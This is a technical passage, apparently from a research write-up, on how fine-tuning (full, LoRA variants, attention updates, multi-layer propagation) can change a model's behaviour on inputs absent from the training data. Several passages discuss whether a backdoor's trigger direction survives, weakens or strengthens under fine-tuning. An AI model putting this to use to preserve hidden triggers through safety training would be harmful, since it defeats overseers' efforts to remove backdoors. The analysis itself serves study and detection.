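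The model's output on an absent token can change even if the token's input row does not. Suppose a token in the data has the row (3, 1) and an absent token has the row (1, 1), and both go straight into a linear layer. With an error signal of 1 and a step size of 0.1, training on the first token changes the layer's weights by −(0.3, 0.1). The absent token's row is still (1, 1), but the layer's output on it falls by 0.4 because the two rows are not orthogonal, even though the tokens' one-hot vectors are.

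Lazić and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They trained small models on logic problems with the embedding matrix frozen at its random initial values, and kept 100 tokens out of the training data. The trained models could still solve problems that used those tokens as symbols, provided the training problems were varied enough. Since training didn't change these tokens' embeddings, the improvement came entirely from the other layers. Ordinary models with trainable embeddings failed the same test.

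Freezing the input table also raised perplexity only slightly in the Telugu experiments. After 300 steps, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B reached a perplexity of 16.16 with all its input rows frozen, compared with 15.95 when Liu and colleagues trained them with separate clipping. Most of the adaptation to Telugu therefore did not need new input vectors. Similarly, if a backdoor's trigger is a rare token, fine-tuning on data without that token may leave its row exactly as it was while changing the layers that turn the row into the hidden behaviour.

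## Can low-rank adapters change weights outside the span of the data?

Low-rank adapters can change a layer's response to a direction that never occurs in the fine-tuning data, even under plain gradient descent. This happens because a standard adapter starts from a random matrix, and most of that matrix usually lies outside the training span S.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights W₀ and trains a product of two thin matrices next to them:

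y = W₀a + BAa

A has r rows and d columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The rank r is usually between 4 and 64, while d is in the thousands. A turns the activation into r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights instead of nearly 17 million. (Most software also multiplies BA by a constant, which the formulas below leave out.)

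### The two gradients

A and B are both linear layers, so each has an outer product as its gradient. The input of A is a, and its error signal is Bᵀδ, because its output reaches the loss through B. The input of B is Aa, and its error signal is δ. Therefore

∂L/∂A = (Bᵀδ)aᵀ

∂L/∂B = δ(Aa)ᵀ

*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes these gradients as BᵀG and GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix.

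Every row of A's gradient is a multiple of a, so the changes to A stay in S. If u is orthogonal to S, then Au keeps its initial value A₀u throughout training. But B multiplies everything in A, including the part of A₀ that lies outside S. Training therefore changes the layer's output on u by

(B − B₀)A₀u

Standard LoRA starts with random values in A₀ and with B₀ = 0, so the adapter has no effect at first. The change on u is therefore BA₀u, which is generally nonzero once training changes B.

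In the running example, a = (3, 1), u = (1, −3), the error signal is 1 and the step size is 0.1. Let A₀ = (0.5, 0.5) and B₀ = 0. The gradient for A is zero at the first step because B is zero. The gradient for B is A₀a = 2, so B becomes −0.2. The adapter now changes the output on a by −0.2 × 2 = −0.4. Since A₀u = −1, it also changes the output on u by +0.2.

With the starting values swapped, so that A₀ = (0, 0) and B₀ = 1, the first step moves A to −(0.3, 0.1) and leaves B unchanged. This is the same weight change as in full fine-tuning. The output on u does not change in this step or any later one, because A₀u = 0.

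*The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) compares these two initialisations. In its theory of very wide networks, a random A with a zero B allows higher learning rates, while the swapped version trains B too little. Its experiments on language models also favoured the random A on average. However, *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) found almost no difference on seven language tasks with RoBERTa-large, with average scores of 87.7 for the random A and 87.8 for the swapped version. Swapping may therefore restore span confinement with little loss in performance, but only with an optimiser that keeps updates within the span, which Adam does not.

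### How large is the leak?

A random A₀ has no preferred direction, so if S has s dimensions, on average a fraction 1 − s/d of the squared length of A₀ lies outside S. In a layer of width d = 4,096, this fraction is 97.6 per cent when S has 100 dimensions and 50 per cent when S has 2,048.

The effect on outputs also depends on the rank. After one step on a single activation a, the output on any input x changes in proportion to

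(A₀a)·(A₀x)

The adapter's first-step change on an input x is proportional to (A₀a)·(A₀x), where full fine-tuning has a·x. When x = a, this dot product is the squared length of A₀a, a sum of r positive terms. When x is a direction u orthogonal to a and of the same length, the r terms have random signs and partly cancel. The change on u is then typically 1/√r times the change on a, or about 35 per cent at rank 8 and 9 per cent at rank 128. This ratio does not depend on the layer's width. The sign of the change on u depends on the random draw of A₀, and over many draws the first-step changes on u average to zero.

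More training examples can make the leak worse. Suppose a layer with one output receives 100 mutually orthogonal activations of equal length, with error signals of equal size. At rank 8, the first step changes the output on u by about √(100/8), or 3.5, times the amount that one activation contributes to its own output. The training inputs also interfere with each other this way. Later steps correct their outputs because the loss covers them, but the loss has no term for the output on u.

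The size of A₀ matters over a longer run. A grows inside S during training, while its part outside S stays fixed. If A₀ is small, the fixed part soon becomes a small share of A. Take the earlier regression example, in which the pretrained weights are (1, −3) and training raises the output on a from 0 to 10. Gradient descent on the full weights leaves the output on u at 10. With very small steps, a rank-one adapter gives these results:

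| Starting value of A | Final output on u |
|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05) | 9.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 8.3 |
| (5, 5) | 5.0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), with A frozen | 5.0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 13.5 |

If u is what a backdoor's trigger adds to the activation, training on the same data would weaken the trigger's contribution with one random seed and strengthen it with another.

Once the model fits its data, the error signals vanish and the leak stops growing. Weight decay then slowly reduces it. In LoRA, decay usually acts only on A and B, so it shrinks A₀u but leaves the pretrained response W₀u unchanged. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay strength of 0.1, A₀u would shrink by about 18 per cent in 10,000 steps.

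It is less clear how far A moves in practice. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on several tasks and found that the trained B matrices were similar when the task was the same, and that the trained A matrices were similar when they had started from the same random values, even if the tasks differed. This suggests that A stays close to A₀, which would make the leak nearly as large as with a frozen A.

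Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *LoRA-One*, found that A moved more. They measured the angle between the directions in A and the main input directions of the first full fine-tuning gradient, on a scale where 1 means orthogonal. When they fine-tuned the language model T5 on a paraphrase task, the average fell from about 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4. The gradient's rows lie in S, so much of A had apparently moved into S.

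They also prove that gradient descent turns A towards these directions in a linear model. A smaller A₀ gives closer alignment but slows training. The proof assumes more training examples than input dimensions, with inputs spread evenly in all directions, so no direction is orthogonal to the data. It supports the idea that A rotates, but it can't establish how much of A₀ remains outside a smaller span.

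In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) found that the length of A stayed within about 5 per cent of its starting value during the first three epochs of BERT classification runs, but grew to 5.7 times that value in Llama-3.1-8B reasoning runs. The Llama runs started with an A₀ about 17 times smaller than usual for a model of that width. With a standard A₀, the same absolute movement would be only about a third of A₀'s length.

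### Which way should A₀ point?

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the random A₀, mostly to speed up training or improve accuracy. Some also prevent weight changes outside S, because their A₀ lies inside S.

*Astra* (2026) explains that PiSSA initializes A and B from the largest singular components of the pretrained weights and freezes the rest. The rows of A₀ therefore point in the input directions to which the pretrained layer responds most strongly, whether or not those directions appear in the fine-tuning data. If the layer responds strongly to a trigger's direction u, A₀u could be large. MiLoRA uses the smallest singular components, so the rows of its A₀ point in directions to which the layer responds weakly. Neither method uses the fine-tuning data to choose these directions.

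*LoRA-One* initializes both matrices from the main singular components of the first full fine-tuning gradient. The rows of A₀ therefore lie in S, and A₀u = 0. With plain gradient descent, the whole adapter then stays in the span. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) uses an average of gradients from several early training steps, so the rows of A₀ lie in the span of the activations from those steps.

Activations can serve the same purpose without a gradient. *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning via Explained Variance Adaptation* (2024) initializes A with the directions in which the activations for the new task vary most. Subedi and colleagues' PivotLoRA is similar but uses activations only from positions that matter for the prediction. After a few epochs, they replace the rows of A with orthonormal rows and adjust B so that BA does not change. The new rows have the same span as the old ones, so this step can't add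 a new direction to A.

*LoRA-DA* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) chooses A₀ based partly on how precisely the data determine each weight. Its formula penalises directions about which the data carry little information, which should steer A₀ away from directions outside S. The paper criticises methods that use only the gradient, including *LoRA-One*, partly because real activations are far from evenly spread.

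Choosing directions from the data helps most when there are few examples. When Subedi and colleagues trained BERT on 64 labelled news articles, a version of their method without the later adjustment reached 75.1 per cent accuracy, against 64.0 per cent for ordinary LoRA. A random A₀ with the new method's learning rates reached only 44.4 per cent, so the learning rates alone did not explain the improvement. But the random A₀ was also much larger, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of direction. With full training sets, PivotLoRA scored an average of 0.4 points higher than LoRA across six tasks.

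*LoRA-One* reports that Llama 2-7B, trained on 100,000 examples, solved 28.7 per cent of a set of programming problems with a data-based start and 25.9 per cent with standard LoRA. On school-level mathematics problems, the scores were 60.4 and 59.3 per cent. A data-based start can therefore help on the task being trained, but these scores do not measure whether the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs changes less.

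### Freezing A

Some methods train only B. The weight change is then (B − B₀)A₀, so its rows always lie in the span of the rows of A₀, whatever the training inputs are. An adapter with a frozen random A can change the response to u, but it cannot change the response to an input orthogonal to all r rows of A₀, even one in the training data.

Freezing A also removes the problem with Adam, because the rows of BA₀ are combinations of the rows of A₀ no matter how Adam rescales the entries of B. If a developer chose the rows of A₀ from the fine-tuning activations and then froze them, the adapter would stay inside the span under any optimiser. Weight decay on B would not take it outside the span either, since it does not change the pretrained weights.

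*LoRA-FA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) freezes a random A, mainly to save memory. The gradient for B requires only the r numbers in Aa for each token, so the adapter need not store all d entries of a for backpropagation. The method also rescales B's gradient so that each plain gradient step is as close as possible to a full fine-tuning step. The result is the full gradient with its rows projected onto the span of A₀.

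They argue that freezing A does not reduce expressive power, because B can compensate for a random A. This is true on the training data in the running example, where the adapter with a frozen A₀ = (0.5, 0.5) fits the target exactly, but the final output on u is 5 instead of 10. In general, B can fully compensate only if the training activations span at most r dimensions, a case that Zhu and colleagues also describe. Even then, two adapters that give the same output on every training input can give different outputs outside S.

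The evidence on accuracy is mixed. With RoBERTa-base, *LoRA-FA* reports an average of 87.5 on six language tasks, compared with 87.3 for full fine-tuning and 81.9 for LoRA. But *CARE-LoRA* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports scores 4.3 and 7.4 points higher than LoRA-FA's on two collections of language tasks, at the same rank. Its method stores a compressed version of each activation and uses it to approximate A's gradient, so A can move out of its initial subspace with little extra memory.

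Zhu and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with random frozen matrices, training B with A frozen gives at least as good a fit as training A with B frozen, with high probability when the width is much larger than the rank. Freezing B limits the outputs to r random directions, which training A cannot change. Freezing A discards part of the input, which does less harm if the input is redundant.

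They also fine-tuned image classifiers on one style of image and tested them on others. These are the accuracies at rank 8 on the unfamiliar styles:

| Dataset | Train both | Train B only | Train A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 56.4% | 75.8% | 72.5% |
| PACS | 75.6% | 72.6% | 66.3% |
| OfficeHome | 74.5% | 77.7% | 73.7% |

Training only B did better than training only A on all three datasets, and better than training both matrices on two of them. Under plain gradient descent from A₀ = 0, training only A would have kept the changes inside the span. Staying in the span therefore does not guarantee better results on unfamiliar inputs, although the limit on outputs may explain most of the difference.

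### Protecting pretrained knowledge

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Null*, choose A₀ to protect particular inputs. They ran 256 questions from NQ Open, a set of factual questions, through the pretrained model and recorded the activations at each layer. They then found the r directions that these activations used least. A₀ and B₀ come from the part of the pretrained weights that acts on those directions, and the rest of the weights stay frozen. Since A₀x is close to zero for each recorded activation x, changes to B have little effect on these inputs. The first version of the method trains both matrices, and the second freezes A to preserve this property throughout training. (Similar methods exist for full fine-tuning.)

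They tested factual knowledge before and after fine-tuning Llama 2-7B on mathematics. TriviaQA is another set of factual questions, and GSM8K measures the new mathematical skill:

| Method | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.5% | 18.8% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.6% | 3.2% | 50.6% |
| LoRA | 46.0% | 1.2% | 43.0% |
| PiSSA | 43.7% | 2.3% | 51.7% |
| LoRA-FA | 45.0% | 3.1% | 35.6% |
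| LoRA-Null, both trained | 50.0% | 8.0% | 44.4% |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen | 51.0% | 9.8% | 39.7% |

All the adapters in the table have rank 128. The most informative comparison is between LoRA-FA and LoRA-Null, because both freeze A but start the adapter differently. LoRA-Null retained more factual knowledge and also learned more mathematics. TriviaQA is the fairer test of retention, since LoRA-Null used NQ Open questions to choose its directions.

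Even so, the NQ Open score fell by almost half. The chosen directions are only approximately orthogonal to the recorded activations, and 256 questions can't cover everything the model knows. The guarantee also assumes the layer's inputs stay fixed during training.

The advantage did not hold in every case. After Llama-3-8B was trained on code, LoRA-FA scored 62.8 per cent on TriviaQA and 15.9 per cent on NQ Open, while LoRA-Null with a frozen A scored 61.8 and 12.8 per cent. However, LoRA-FA had learned less, scoring 40.4 per cent on a programming test against LoRA-Null's 45.7.

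LoRA-Null might affect hidden behaviour and factual knowledge in opposite ways. Its A₀ points in directions that ordinary factual questions barely activate, but a rare trigger might activate some of them. If the fine-tuning data also activate those directions enough to change B, the adapter could change the response to the trigger more than one with a random A₀ would. Tang and colleagues did not test this.

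Retained knowledge measures the leak only indirectly, because a model can also lose factual accuracy through changes inside S or because fine-tuning altered the form of its answers. None of these experiments measures the adapter's response to the part of an unseen input that lies outside S.

Anyone with the adapter, its starting values and the fine-tuning data could make that measurement. For an unseen input, let v be the part of its activation outside S. If B started at zero, the adapter's response to v splits into two terms:

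BAv = BA₀v + B(A − A₀)v

BA₀v is the part that comes from the initial values. B(A − A₀)v is zero under plain gradient descent, so with Adam it would show how far the optimiser had moved A outside the span. Even without the data or the starting values, the finished weights show which input directions the adapter affects. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that an adapter has no effect on inputs orthogonal to the right singular vectors of BA. There are at most r of these vectors, but they do not show which of the directions came from the data.

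## How do query and key updates change attention on unseen inputs?

Attention scores depend on the product of two trained matrices, as the output of a low-rank adapter does, and for a similar reason they can change even for a token whose activation is orthogonal to the training span. Under plain gradient descent, such a token keeps its old query and key. But a score combines one token's query with another token's key, so it is only guaranteed to stay the same if both tokens' activations are orthogonal to the span.

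### Three terms in the change of a score

Each attention head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. When a token with activation x gathers information from a token with activation z, the head computes the score

s(x, z) = (W_Q x)·(W_K z)

The vector W_Q x is the query of x, and W_K z is the key of z. A higher score gives z more weight in the mixture that the head adds to x's residual stream. (Models also divide the score by a constant, which the formulas here leave out.)

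If fine-tuning changes the matrices by ΔW_Q and ΔW_K, the score changes by

Δs = (ΔW_Q x)·(W_K z) + (W_Q x)·(ΔW_K z) + (ΔW_Q x)·(ΔW_K z)

where W_Q and W_K are the original weights. The terms come from the query update, the key update and the product of the two.

Let S_Q be the span of the activations that W_Q received during training, and S_K the same for W_K. In a language model's self-attention every token supplies both a query and a key, so the two spans are the same. They can differ in cross-attention, where the queries and keys come from different sequences. Both matrices are linear layers, so ΔW_Q x = 0 if x is orthogonal to S_Q, and ΔW_K z = 0 if z is orthogonal to S_K. That leaves four cases:

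| Query token x | Key token z | Query-update term | Key-update term | Product term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in S_Q | in S_K | can change the score | can change the score | can change the score |
| in S_Q | orthogonal to S_K | can change the score | 0 | 0 |
| orthogonal to S_Q | in S_K | 0 | can change the score | 0 |
| orthogonal to S_Q | orthogonal to S_K | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take a = (3, 1) and u = (1, −3) again, with W_Q and W_K both equal to the identity matrix. Suppose training adds paᵀ to W_Q, with p = (0.1, 0), and leaves W_K unchanged. The query of u does not change, because aᵀu = 0, so its score on the key of a is still 0. The query of a changes from (3, 1) to (4, 1), and its score on the key of u rises from 0 to 1.

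Most activations lie partly inside the span, so their attention scores mix all four cases. If a backdoor's trigger is near the start of a prompt, the later tokens that attend to it are mostly ordinary ones, whose activations lie largely inside the span. Fine-tuning can therefore raise or lower their attention to the trigger, even if everything distinctive about the trigger's activation is orthogonal to the span.

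Freezing one matrix gives a stronger guarantee. If fine-tuning trains W_K but not W_Q, only the key-update term remains, so every query gives a token orthogonal to S_K the same score as before.

### Where the leak comes from

The update in the example was chosen for easy arithmetic, and a real gradient step has less freedom. *Reversed Attention* (2024) derives the gradients for GPT-style attention layers. For a training pair with activations x₁ and z₁, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to their score. The pair contributes

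∂L/∂W_Q = g (W_K z₁) x₁ᵀ

∂L/∂W_K = g (W_Q x₁) z₁ᵀ

The error signal for the query is a multiple of the key, and the other way round. To first order in the step size η, this pair changes the score of any other pair by

−ηg [ (x₁·x)(W_K z₁ · W_K z) + (W_Q x₁ · W_Q x)(z₁·z) ]

The first product compares x with the training activation x₁ directly, but it compares z with z₁ only after W_K has been applied to both. A key matrix generally doesn't preserve right angles, so the product can be nonzero even when z and z₁ are orthogonal. In the example, W_K is the identity, which does preserve right angles, so a real gradient step that used only a as a key would have left the score of a on u at 0. If W_K instead doubles the first coordinate, the keys of a and u are (6, 1) and (2, −3). Their dot product is 9, so the score can change.

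*The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) finds the same two terms in a different way. A head's scores all depend on the single matrix W_QᵀW_K, which a standard transformer never stores or trains directly. Gradient descent changes this matrix through a rank-one term from each factor. If a model did train the combined matrix directly, the bracket above would be just (x₁·x)(z₁·z), which would be zero if either token were orthogonal to the data.

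A head's keys often have 64 or 128 entries, while activations have thousands. If W_K were a random matrix with 128 rows, the keys of two orthogonal activations would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 in magnitude, the same as for a random adapter of rank 128. Trained key matrices aren't random, so the actual similarity probably varies a lot between heads.

### One changed score affects the whole row

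Softmax turns a query's scores into attention weights by dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them:

mⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Every score appears in the denominator, so changing one score changes every weight. Suppose a query has equal scores for four keys, so each key has a weight of 25 per cent. If one score rises by 1, that key's weight becomes 47.5 per cent and each of the others falls to 17.5 per cent. The effect on the other weights is small when the key had little weight before the change. With 1,000 equal scores, the same rise would lower each of the other weights by less than 0.2 per cent of its value.

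A head's output at one position is therefore guaranteed to stay exactly the same only if the query token's activation is orthogonal to S_Q and the activation of every token it can attend to is orthogonal to S_K. The guarantee is lost if even one of those attended tokens has a component in S_K. The value matrix, which supplies the vectors that attention mixes, adds no further condition because it receives the same activations as W_K.

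*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* describes how this coupling makes it difficult to add a new key to an attention layer without changing what the layer computes. One choice of the new value vector keeps the output for the current query the same, but the outputs for other queries still change because the new key also enters their denominators.

A key bias has no effect because it adds the same number to all of a query's scores, which multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. A query bias b does affect attention, because it adds b·(W_K z) to the score, and this term differs from key to key. Training the query bias can therefore change attention even between two tokens that are both orthogonal to the span. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out that queries and keys are otherwise interchangeable, and that the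 asymmetry comes only from the direction in which softmax normalises.

Adding the same vector to every key also leaves softmax attention unchanged, and pretrained models seem to contain such shifts. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) measured them on 5,000 images using a ratio, which was about 0.5 in a pretrained image model and 0.07 in a randomly initialised one. When the researchers replaced softmax attention with a layer that responds to key shifts, fine-tuning quickly broke down numerically, and they had to centre the keys.

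The same property affects the gradients. As Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, note, a change that raises all scores equally receives no gradient, so the derivatives gⱼ for one query always sum to zero. Write each key token's activation as μ + rⱼ, where μ is the component that all activations share. For a query vector q, the gradient of W_K is

q Σⱼ gⱼ(μ + rⱼ)ᵀ = q Σⱼ gⱼrⱼᵀ

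The common component μ drops out of the gradient of W_K. In most weight matrices μ acts like a bias, but in W_K it does so only if it overlaps with the deviations rⱼ. The gradient of W_Q keeps μ, because its rows come from the query tokens, which contain μ.

### Rotary encoding, normalised queries and shared keys

Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The rotation has no trained weights and comes after W_Q and W_K, so if an update leaves a query or key unchanged before the rotation, it also leaves it unchanged afterward. The table of cases therefore holds at every distance between tokens.

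Rotation changes the size of the remaining terms. If the relative rotation turns the key u = (1, −3) by 90 degrees, to (3, 1), the update in the example raises the score by 3 instead of 1. Rotation can also tilt a training key towards u, so the leak can occur even when W_K is the identity. With rotation, μ no longer cancels exactly in the gradient of W_K, because each gⱼ multiplies a differently rotated copy of the query.

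Some models, such as Gemma 3, normalise queries and keys before taking their dot product. A token orthogonal to the span still keeps its query and key unless fine-tuning also trains the gains that follow the normalisation. But when an activation has parts both inside and outside the span, the two parts no longer act independently. In the example, training moves the query of a + u from (4, −2) to (5, −2). Without normalisation, the part of the query that comes from u contributes 10 to the score on key u both before and after training. If the model scales the query to length 1, that contribution falls from 2.24 to 1.86, because training has made the rest of the query longer.

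In many models, several query heads share one key matrix to save memory. The gradient for the shared matrix sums the error signals from all of those heads, but the matrix's inputs are the same activations as before, so the span does not grow. However, a key update that reduces the loss through one head will usually change the scores in the others.

### Which conditions keep old outputs fixed?

Researchers in continual learning, where a model learns one task after another, use this algebra to look for updates that leave the outputs on old tasks unchanged. *Janus-LoRA* (2026) applies the condition for a linear layer, ΔWz = 0 for every old activation z, separately to the key and value matrices. If the query matrix is frozen and the inputs to an attention block don't change, those two conditions are enough to keep that block's outputs unchanged.

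Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Replay-Free Continual Low-Rank Adaptation with Dynamic Memory*, also freeze the query matrix, but they remove the key-update term by constraining the output side of the update. They protect only the class token, the one vector that an image model's classifier reads. The class token's attention scores stay fixed if ΔW_K produces only vectors orthogonal to its query, whatever the key tokens are. With ten tasks on the ImageNet-R image set, this approach cut forgetting (the average drop from a task's best accuracy) from 26.0 to 4.7 points. The method may not enforce the key condition exactly, because the published formula projects the key and value updates on the same side, although the key condition concerns the output side and the value condition concerns the input side.

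Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest test of the algebra in *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning*. They freeze an image model's weights and train a few extra vectors, called prompts, which the image's tokens can attend to in each layer. If we ignore normalisation, changing a prompt by Δp changes an old image token x's score on that prompt by (W_Q x)·(W_K Δp). To preserve the outputs for old images, they require this change to be zero for every old token in every head. They also require the changes to the prompts to cancel when weighted by the attention they receive. They penalise changes in the prompts' mean and spread so that normalisation doesn't upset either condition.

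An earlier method, PGP, used the simpler condition x·Δp = 0, as if attention were a linear layer. Lu and colleagues compared the two under the same training settings. The table gives forgetting in percentage points, with ten tasks for each dataset:

| Condition on the prompts | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 19.4 | 25.7 |
| x·Δp = 0 (PGP) | 12.0 | 18.9 | 25.2 |
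| Unchanged scores only | 6.9 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| Full method | 3.3 | 5.1 | 8.5 |

The linear condition barely helped, while the condition that includes W_Q and W_K removed 44 to 58 per cent of the forgetting by itself. Part of PGP's weakness may have another cause. The follow-up paper, *Gradient Projection For Continual Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2024), explains that PGP added the prompt and input directions together before computing the projection, which can fail when the two sets point in very different directions.

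When fine-tuning trains the matrices themselves, without any such condition, attention on old inputs can change a lot. In *Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the query, key and value matrices of an image model on ten tasks, one after another. Afterwards, the model attended to quite different parts of the first task's images. They used Adam, and images from different tasks have a lot in common, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from directions outside the span.

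None of these conditions is necessary, because changes to the queries and keys can cancel out. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and undoing it in the keys leaves every score unchanged. In the simplest case, doubling W_Q and halving W_K makes the three terms in Δs equal to s, −s/2 and −s/2, which add up to zero.

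State-space models such as Mamba have the same freedom. *Mamba-CL* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions for keeping such a model's old outputs fixed. Three cover linear layers that compute, from each token, a step size, what to write into the model's running summary and what to read out of it. These conditions closely resemble ΔWz = 0. The fourth covers A, a set of trained decay rates that apply to every input, much as normalisation gains do. Only the product of A and the step size matters, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. The paper describes its conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

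Because the step size is always positive, the fourth condition, taken literally, forbids any change to A. They used an approximate version and found that constraining A mattered relatively little. Constraining the step size mattered most, since the step size affects both how the summary decays and what enters it. With all the constraints in place, including one on the linear layer that follows, forgetting over ten CIFAR-100 tasks fell from 53.9 to 2.6 points.

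## Does the argument hold through nonlinearities, residual connections and many layers?

Span confinement extends from one layer to a whole network only for an input that is orthogonal to the training data at every layer. Real prompts almost never meet this condition. For other inputs, updating an early layer changes the activations that later layers receive, even if the later weights stay the same.

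### The whole-network result

Suppose fine-tuning uses plain gradient descent without weight decay and trains only the weight matrices of linear layers, leaving biases, normalisation gains and embeddings fixed. Suppose also that when the original model runs on a new prompt, each token's input to every linear layer is orthogonal to that layer's training span. Then the fine-tuned model gives exactly the same output on this prompt as the original model.

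The proof is by induction on the layers. The embeddings are fixed, so the lowest linear layer receives the same vectors x as before. These are orthogonal to the span of its training inputs, so ΔWx = 0 and the layer's outputs don't change. Everything between one linear layer and the next (the nonlinear function, the normalisation, the softmax in attention, the addition to the residual stream) is a fixed function, so it returns the same outputs for the same inputs. The next linear layer therefore also receives its original activations, which are orthogonal to the span of its own training inputs. The same step applies to each later layer, so the network's output doesn't change.

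The proof requires nothing of the updates except that ΔWx = 0 at every layer. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same induction for a method that makes a model forget one set of texts after another. The method removes from each update the directions that earlier texts used. *PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) proves the result for a plain stack of layers with any nonlinearity between them.

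Belieni and colleagues say that their training runs meet the conditions only approximately, because they use AdamW with weight decay, train the embeddings and gains, and compute in low precision. Even if the conditions held exactly, the theorem would not cover a paraphrase of a protected text, because the paraphrase's activations can include directions that are absent from the original's.

### Why real prompts don't meet the condition

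The induction can work even if the nonlinear function doesn't preserve right angles, but the condition is then hard to meet. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the dot product of two of them is zero only if no neuron is active on both inputs. In the running example, ReLU turns a = (3, 1) and u = (1, −3) into (3, 1) and (1, 0), whose dot product is 3.

Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, study this effect in ReLU networks with random weights. If two activations in a very wide network meet at an angle θ, the cosine of their angle one layer later is

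[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

For orthogonal inputs, the cosine similarity after one layer is 1/π, or about 0.32. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.49 after two layers, 0.60 after three and about 0.87 after ten. Jakub and Nica found that the angle shrinks even faster in networks of realistic width. Transformers have trained weights, normalisation and residual connections, so these figures don't apply to them directly.

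Llama, Gemma and Qwen use a gated feed-forward block, which applies the nonlinear function to the output of one matrix and multiplies the result entry by entry with the output of another. The products can have either sign, so the argument about ReLU doesn't apply. With wide, random and independent matrices, orthogonal inputs would stay nearly orthogonal, because positive and negative products would cancel on average. This cancellation isn't guaranteed for trained matrices.

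Normalisation gains can also change the angle between vectors, even when fine-tuning leaves the gains fixed. Gains of (1, 2) turn the orthogonal vectors a = (3, 1) and u = (1, −3) into (3, 2) and (1, −6), whose dot product is −9.

Attention mixes tokens, so a token unlike the training data can pick up content from familiar tokens before it. Many models also start every prompt with the same special token. No other token comes before it, so its activations are the same in every prompt. If the fine-tuning data include this token, its activations lie in the training span at every layer, so no prompt meets the condition exactly.

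The residual stream carries familiar content to later layers. In a Llama 3.2 model, Adila and colleagues found that the feed-forward output was only 40 to 70 per cent as large as the stream after the block, so much of the stream came from attention and earlier layers. The stream can therefore keep a component that nearly all tokens share, such as the mean activation μ, in the input of every later layer.

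### How an early update reaches later layers

Suppose a network has two linear layers with nothing between them. The first layer's weights are the identity matrix, and the second layer has a single output with weights (0, 1). The network trains on a = (3, 1), with an error signal of 0.5 at the output and a step size of 0.1. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the second layer's weights, so the first layer's error signal is (0, 0.5). The first layer's update is therefore qaᵀ, with q = (0, −0.05).

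The new input a + u = (4, −2) has a dot product of 10 with a, so the first layer's output moves by 10q, from (4, −2) to (4, −2.5). This equals 0.95a + 1.15u, so the second layer now receives 15 per cent more of u. The second layer's own update is a multiple of a, so its output for u is still −3, but the contribution of u to the final output has changed from −3 to −3.45.

The extra 0.15u comes from a. Even without u, the training input now reaches the second layer as (3, 0.5), which is 0.95a + 0.15u. If u is what a backdoor's trigger adds to a prompt, the trigger still adds exactly u to the second layer's input.

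With a nonlinearity between the layers, an update can change the trigger's effect on the output even if the first layer's response to u stays the same. Suppose the nonlinearity is a ReLU and the second layer initially receives (3, 1) without the trigger and (4, 0) with it. After one update to the first layer, it receives (3, 0.5) and (4, 0). If the second layer's weights stay at (0, 1), the trigger lowers the output by 1 before the update and by only 0.5 after it.

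The update has also moved the second layer's training input to (3, 0.5), which is not orthogonal to u. This is span drift, and from the next step on, training can change the second layer's response to u as well.

The direction of the drift depends on the layer above. When one linear layer feeds directly into another, the chain rule gives δ₁ = W₂ᵀδ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the error signals of the lower and upper layers. The component of the lower layer's error signal along u is therefore

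u·δ₁ = (W₂u)·δ₂

If the upper layer's existing response to u, W₂u, would raise or lower the training loss, the gradient at the lower layer's output has a nonzero component along u, and training changes how much of u the lower layer produces. Fine-tuning can therefore start to use a direction that its data never activated. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on all the training data is an exception, because no error signal passes through it.

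Activation drift can be large enough to reveal what a model was fine-tuned to do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measured activations at the middle layer, so the upper half of each model received the shifts it found on unrelated text as part of its input. The researchers gave these shifts to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. In their tests, the agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The shifts were measured on the first five tokens of each text, so they may be smaller at later tokens.

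### A formula for the whole network

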